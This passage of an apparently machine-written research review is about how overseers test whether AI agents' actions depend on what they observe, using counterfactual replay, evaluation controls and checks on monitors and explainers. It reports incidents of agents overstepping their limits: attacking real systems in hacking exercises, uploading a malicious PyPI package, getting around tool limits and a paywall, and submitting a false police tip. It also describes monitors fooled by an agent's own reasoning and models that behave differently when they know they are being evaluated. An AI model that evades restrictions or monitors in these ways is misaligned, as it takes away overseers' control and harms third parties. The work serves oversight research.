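| None | 0.43 | 0.79 |
| Supplied texts only | 0.82 | 0.49 |
| Mixed data | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Mixed data, then RESET-S | 0.92 | 0.77 |

The faithfulness measure checks whether the text supports the answer, so a model can score well by copying. RESET-S also selects its training answers using measures similar to those behind its final scores, although it did well on datasets it wasn't trained on. The tests didn't include texts altered to contradict the model's knowledge, so they don't show whether the model would follow the text or its own knowledge when the two conflict.

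### How far do the gains carry over?

The table compares what each training method improved beyond its own training examples, and where the improvement was small or absent.

| Method | Training material | Improved | Little or no improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual examples | Passages with swapped names | Altered biographies | Altered quotations |
| Query-key tuning | General instructions | Invented world events | Altered biographies and quotations |
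| Constructed plots | Plots with 8 or 12 points | Denser plots, older coordinate questions | Marked plots and tables in other formats |
| MDPO | Preferences about images | False claims about images | Invented details on three other models, compared with DPO |
| Context-DPO | Passages with altered facts | Altered Natural Questions, corrected facts in prompts | Conflicts that involve reasoning |
| PAPO | Visual reasoning problems | Counting | Logic puzzles with images |

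None of these experiments tested whether training a model to use one kind of evidence, such as images, made it better at using another, such as documents. Faithfulness-gated rewards for search agents and consistency rewards for written reasoning also each applied to only one kind of evidence.

The constructed plots provide the strongest support for the claim that training made a model depend more on its evidence, because blind training and counterfactual pairs rule out most other explanations. The plots are also the most artificial material. MDPO and PAPO use more realistic images but contrast an intact image with a damaged one, so a model can learn to react to the damage without learning to detect the one detail that separates two intact images. Contrasting two intact images with different correct answers would be closer to the skill that users need, but such pairs take a lot of work to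 make from photographs.

The document methods have a different weakness, since their tests mostly count following a false passage as a success. After Context-DPO, 98.4% of Llama3-8B's replies to the altered Natural Questions contained the false answer. Following passages this closely is useful if they are a company's own up-to-date records, but dangerous if they come from an open web search. Training sets one level of reliance on passages for every source, whereas a developer using CK-PLUG can choose a different level for each.

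## What can an overseer conclude from an agent's observations and actions?

An overseer is a person or model that checks what an agent did, usually by reading a log of its observations and actions. Suppose a coding agent runs its tests, receives the message "all tests passed", and releases a new version of the program. The overseer can tell from this log that the release came after the message, but not whether it depended on the message, because a careful agent and an agent that releases after every test run, whatever the result, could leave exactly the same log.

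An agent's observations also include error messages, denied permissions and requests to stop. If an agent stops soon after someone asks it to, it may have obeyed the request, or it may just have finished its task.

### Finding causes in a log

Researchers often explain an agent's failure by having a person or a model read the finished log and name the cause. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that this can't separate a cause from something else that happened in the same run. For example, one widely used list of failure types includes not verifying results, but its creators also found this in many successful runs. A skipped check in a failed run may therefore not have contributed to the failure.

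Patterns in logs can be misleading. In one analysis of an agent-safety benchmark, responses from online services carried the malicious text in 84.9% of the successful attacks. This pattern came from the benchmark's design, since 84.6% of the labelled tasks delivered the text that way, so it doesn't show that agents trust those responses too much.

The agent's written reasoning may help, but reasoning can leave out what determined the action.

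### Replaying the moment before an action

Counterfactual replay turns a moment in an agent's run into a counterfactual pair:

1. Choose an action, and the observation that may have caused it.
2. Restore the agent and its environment to their state just before that observation.
3. Prepare two versions of the observation, the original and one with a single fact changed.
4. Let the agent choose its next action many times from each version.
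5. Compare how often it chooses each action.

The overseer needs to replay the original version as well, because the log contains only one sample of what the agent might have done. If the overseer replayed only the changed version and the agent acted differently, the difference could be due to chance.

*Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (2026) describes the same procedure for a physics simulator, where a fixed random seed makes the two branches identical except for the effects of the change. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) replays language agents from saved states but changes the action, so it tests whether an action affected the outcome, not whether an observation affected the action.

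Replay can also explain a particular decision, which training monitors can't do. With the mutual-information measures of Wang and colleagues, for example, a developer can detect that an agent's reasoning has stopped depending on its inputs in general.

### What can 20 replays show?

Suppose an overseer replays the release decision 20 times with "all tests passed" and 20 times with "3 tests failed". The table gives invented results for two agents, with approximate 95% intervals.

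| Agent | Releases after "passed" | Releases after "failed" | Difference | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 65 points | 35 to 81 |
| B | 18 of 20 | 16 of 20 | 10 points | −13 to 33 |

Agent A's decision clearly depends on the test result, although 20 replays don't measure the effect precisely. Agent B may be ignoring the result, or a failed test may make it somewhat less likely to release. The overseer would need about 200 replays of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a true drop in its release rate from 90% to 80%.

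Twenty replays can also miss rare actions. If an agent has a 5% chance of deleting a database in each replay, there is about a 36% chance that none of the twenty will show the deletion (0.95²⁰).

Even for agent A, the replays show only a tendency, not whether the test results affected its decision in the logged run. Agent A released the program in five of the 20 replays with failing tests, so it may have released the program in the original run regardless of the test results. It may also overlook a warning less obvious than "3 tests failed".

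### Restoring the right state

Few researchers have replayed agents from a restored state. Pakhomov and Nijkamp had language models classify 41 papers on agent failures. One pass found a single paper that restored a working state partway through a run and continued with the same agent. A stricter pass found three, but the two passes classified several borderline cases differently.

Restoring a state can go wrong without an obvious sign. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states from a benchmark in which tools sometimes fail at random, using a fixed program in place of a language model. Five restored copies of each state always behaved identically to one another, but they differed from the original run in nine of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved files lacked the position in the sequence of random numbers that decided which tool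 calls failed. Once the researchers restored that position too, all 24 states matched the original run.

Comparing only the copies would have suggested that the replay was perfect. Comparing final outcomes would have suggested the same, because the program kept retrying until it succeeded.

Counterfactual replay compares how often actions occur, so it doesn't always need to reproduce the original output exactly. Exact reproduction may be impossible with a model that runs on another company's servers. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests to one such model with the same seed, none of four comparable outputs matched the original.

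An edit that contradicts the environment is harder to interpret. If the overseer changes the message to "3 tests failed" but leaves the program unchanged, the agent can run the tests again and see them pass. The replay then shows only how the agent first responds to the message. To learn what the agent would do with a faulty program, the overseer would have to break the program as well.

The apparent source of an observation can matter as much as its content. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe an experiment in which researchers took wrong claims from a model's own reasoning and presented them, word for word, as coming from a user, a tool or the model's memory. Models then explicitly corrected the claims more often, by 23 to 93 percentage points. An overseer who edits an observation and also moves it to another part of the transcript therefore changes both its content and its apparent source.

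### Replaying real incidents

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during hacking exercises. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it open. Anthropic's first explanation was that the models seemed to believe the targets were simulated. It based this largely on their reasoning, in which they often described the targets that way. It then edited the transcripts of three incidents, replayed them from several points, and concluded that its first explanation had been too generous.

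Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company with almost the same name as the fictional target. The table shows how often it acted against the company's site in the replays, counting cases where it only read pages.

| Added to the transcript | Acted against the site |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% |
| A registration record showing an established business | 67% |
| A notice on the site that access is not permitted | 23% |
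| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

Opus 4.7's decision depended on whether it seemed to have permission, and further evidence that the company was real made little difference. This fits its reasoning, where it had already described the site as real. Judging by the percentages, there were probably 48 replays of each version, so the registration record could still have had an effect of almost 20 points in either direction.

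Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public collection from which most Python software is installed. Anthropic replayed the moment just before the model committed to this plan, adding stronger signs that it was on the real internet. Its reasoning then included the possibility that the target was real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%. But the model still acted outside its test environment in about 45% of replays, about as often as before. An overseer who read only the reasoning would have thought the new evidence had made a large difference.

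A plain statement that the host was on the public internet had more effect. Mythos 5 then never continued with its original upload route, but in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to upload the package.

Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when a reminder to stay within the task's scope was the last thing in the transcript, but in only 40% when three of its own turns came after the reminder. An agent that obeys a stop request at first may therefore not keep obeying it, so an overseer should also replay its later decisions.

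In the longer replays, another Claude model made up the tool outputs, and models also graded the actions. The transcripts already contained a lot of bad behaviour, which may have encouraged more of it. These problems affect every version, so the differences between versions are more trustworthy than the rates themselves.

### Harmless behaviour when a test plants a temptation

Many safety evaluations place something tempting in an agent's environment, such as a password it has no permission to use. Anthropic, for example, has tested agents with opportunities for blackmail and corporate espionage. If the agent does nothing harmful, an overseer would naturally conclude that it resisted the temptation.

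That conclusion assumes that the temptation affected the agent's decision. In Engländer and colleagues' solution-injection experiments, gpt-oss-120b nearly always saw the AppWorld command that offered the complete answer but almost never used it. If the command had offered a stolen password and the agent had treated it the same way, a safety evaluation would have recorded good behaviour in nearly every attempt, even though in most of them the agent never considered using the password.

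This is an inference, since Engländer and colleagues planted useful information and not temptations. But the arithmetic applies to any planted clue:

rate of harm = *p*(clue affects the decision) × *p*(harm | clue affects the decision)

Suppose an agent misuses a planted password in 2% of runs. If the password affected its decision in every run, the agent resisted 98% of the time. But if the password affected its decision in only 5% of runs, the agent misused it in 40% of those.

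An agent that overlooks passwords in tests will also overlook them in real use if nothing about the agent changes, and in that case the low rate of harm is real. But a larger reasoning budget made gpt-oss-120b much more likely to use the solutions it found on Terminal-Bench, and it could also make an agent much more likely to use the passwords it finds.

As a control, the tester could run the same scenario but give the agent permission to use the password and a good reason to do so. If the agent usually uses the password with permission and rarely without it, it is showing restraint. If it rarely uses the password in either case, the tester learns little from its harmless behaviour about what it would do after noticing a password.

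An agent's test results also depend on what it thinks is being tested. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) compared how six models dealt with warnings, restrictions and obstacles in evaluations and in similar real use. All six did worse in the evaluations. Telling a model it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the test's true objective or a false one shifted the results substantially, in opposite directions.

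Anthropic checks its models' internal activity for awareness of being tested. The company's judge model linked that awareness to a specific choice in 43% of the audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). cheema objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour. One way to estimate this would be to replay those choices with the signs of a test removed.

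### Judges and monitors that are models

People can't read millions of transcripts, so developers use models to grade answers, supply rewards and watch for dangerous actions. These models can also ignore their input. A reward model usually learns from pairs of answers, using a loss of the same form as DPO's, so it too can lower the loss by favouring longer answers without using the prompt.

A reward model that ignores the prompt can still look useful. Singhal and colleagues reported in 2023 that a reward based only on length reproduced most of the improvement that reinforcement learning from human preferences produced in their experiments. A reward model could therefore achieve most of that improvement without using the prompt, though this doesn't show that ordinary reward models ignore it.

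The tests for other models also work here. A developer can pair each answer with a different prompt and check whether the answer's score drops. To test a monitor, the developer could take a transcript in which a user approves deleting a folder and change only the user's reply to a refusal. If the monitor gives both transcripts the same score, that score doesn't depend on whether the user gave permission.

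A monitor can also rely on the wrong part of its input. Anthropic tested new monitors that read an agent's reasoning, and the monitors missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the agent's claim that the environment was simulated. But separate copies of Mythos 5, shown the tool outputs one at a time, judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. Running a monitor both with and without the agent's reasoning could reveal such cases, though it would also cause some false alarms when the reasoning contains a good explanation.

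### Explainers that answer from their own knowledge

An overseer may also use an explainer, a model that describes another model's activations in words. The explainer's evidence is the activations, and its prior is what it already knows. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested two such methods on 8-billion-parameter models, using questions about simple facts such as a country's currency.

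With Llama 3.1, the better method answered 64% of the questions correctly from the activations. The same model scored 64% when given the original text and no activations. These questions therefore couldn't show whether the explainer had found anything in the activations beyond the text that produced them.

The researchers invented people and trained only the target model on their biographies, to separate its knowledge from the explainer's. The better method gave the right country for 72% of the people when the details suited the names, but for only 3% when the researchers shuffled the details among them. The explainer had apparently been guessing a likely country from each name. With invented names and invented details, both methods scored zero on all six attributes.

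In the reverse test, which is harder to explain away, the explainer had learned about the invented people and the target model had not. The better method still gave the "right" details 12–45% of the time, depending on the attribute. Some of these were probably lucky guesses, because each attribute had ten or fewer possible values, but none could have come from information about these people in the target model's activations.

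Newer and larger explainers may do better. In its investigation, Anthropic used natural language autoencoders, which write paragraph-long explanations of activations. It warns that these explanations can contain made-up claims. Mythos 5 called the environment simulated in its reasoning for 234 actions, and for 44 of these, the explanations contained a sign that the environment was real. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the model had doubts it didn't express.

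The company says it trusts written reasoning and answers to follow-up questions more than explainers or replays, because researchers have more experience interpreting the first two. That is a weak reason, since the company reached its first explanation of the incidents by relying on written reasoning. A better basis for trust would be to test each method on cases where the right answer is known, as Li and colleagues did with invented people.

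### Ignoring a restriction or working around it

An agent that breaks a rule may have ignored it, or may have noticed it and found a way around it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several cases from real websites. In one group, Claude used link-shortening services to get around limits in its web-fetching tool. Claude would have had little reason to use these services without the limits, so it was almost certainly responding to them.

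Kanchwala's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Paywall To Pull Georgia Vote-Count Data Without Authorisation* describes another case. Claude requested an access token to query a dashboard of vote counts from the US state of Georgia, which normally costs money to access. Claude noticed the barrier but may have seen it as a technical problem rather than a prohibition.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 had been told to invent and perform example tasks on random web pages when it submitted the tip. Its instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but they didn't rule out submitting forms. However, the page made clear that the form was for information about a real killing. The tip also mentioned someone "matching the description", although the page contained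 no description.

Replay can distinguish these failures if the overseer records what the agent does and not just whether its behaviour changes. Suppose an agent needs data from a website. In one version of the task, the site offers the data free, and all three agents in the table below download it in all 20 replays. The table shows invented results for the other version, in which the site requires a paid licence.

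| Agent | Tries to download as usual | Looks for another way in | Asks the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the restriction | 19 | 0 | 1 |
| Works around it | 2 | 16 | 2 |
| Respects it | 1 | 0 | 19 |

The last two agents both depend strongly on the notice, so a measure of evidence reliance alone would give them similar scores.

An agent that ignores restrictions may improve with training to rely more on what it observes, or with reminders closer to the decision, as in the Mythos 5 replays. If an agent works around restrictions instead, the same training might only help it find more workarounds. Such an agent needs to learn when a barrier means it lacks permission, and it needs limits it can't bypass. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that detects attempts to escape a test environment, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts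 a person.

Blocking works whether the agent ignored the rule or evaded it, but only for actions that the classifier detects. A classifier for escape attempts might not have stopped the police tip, because it was an ordinary form submission. Preventing the tip would have required a clearer instruction or better judgement from the model about what the page was for. After finding these cases, Anthropic turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.
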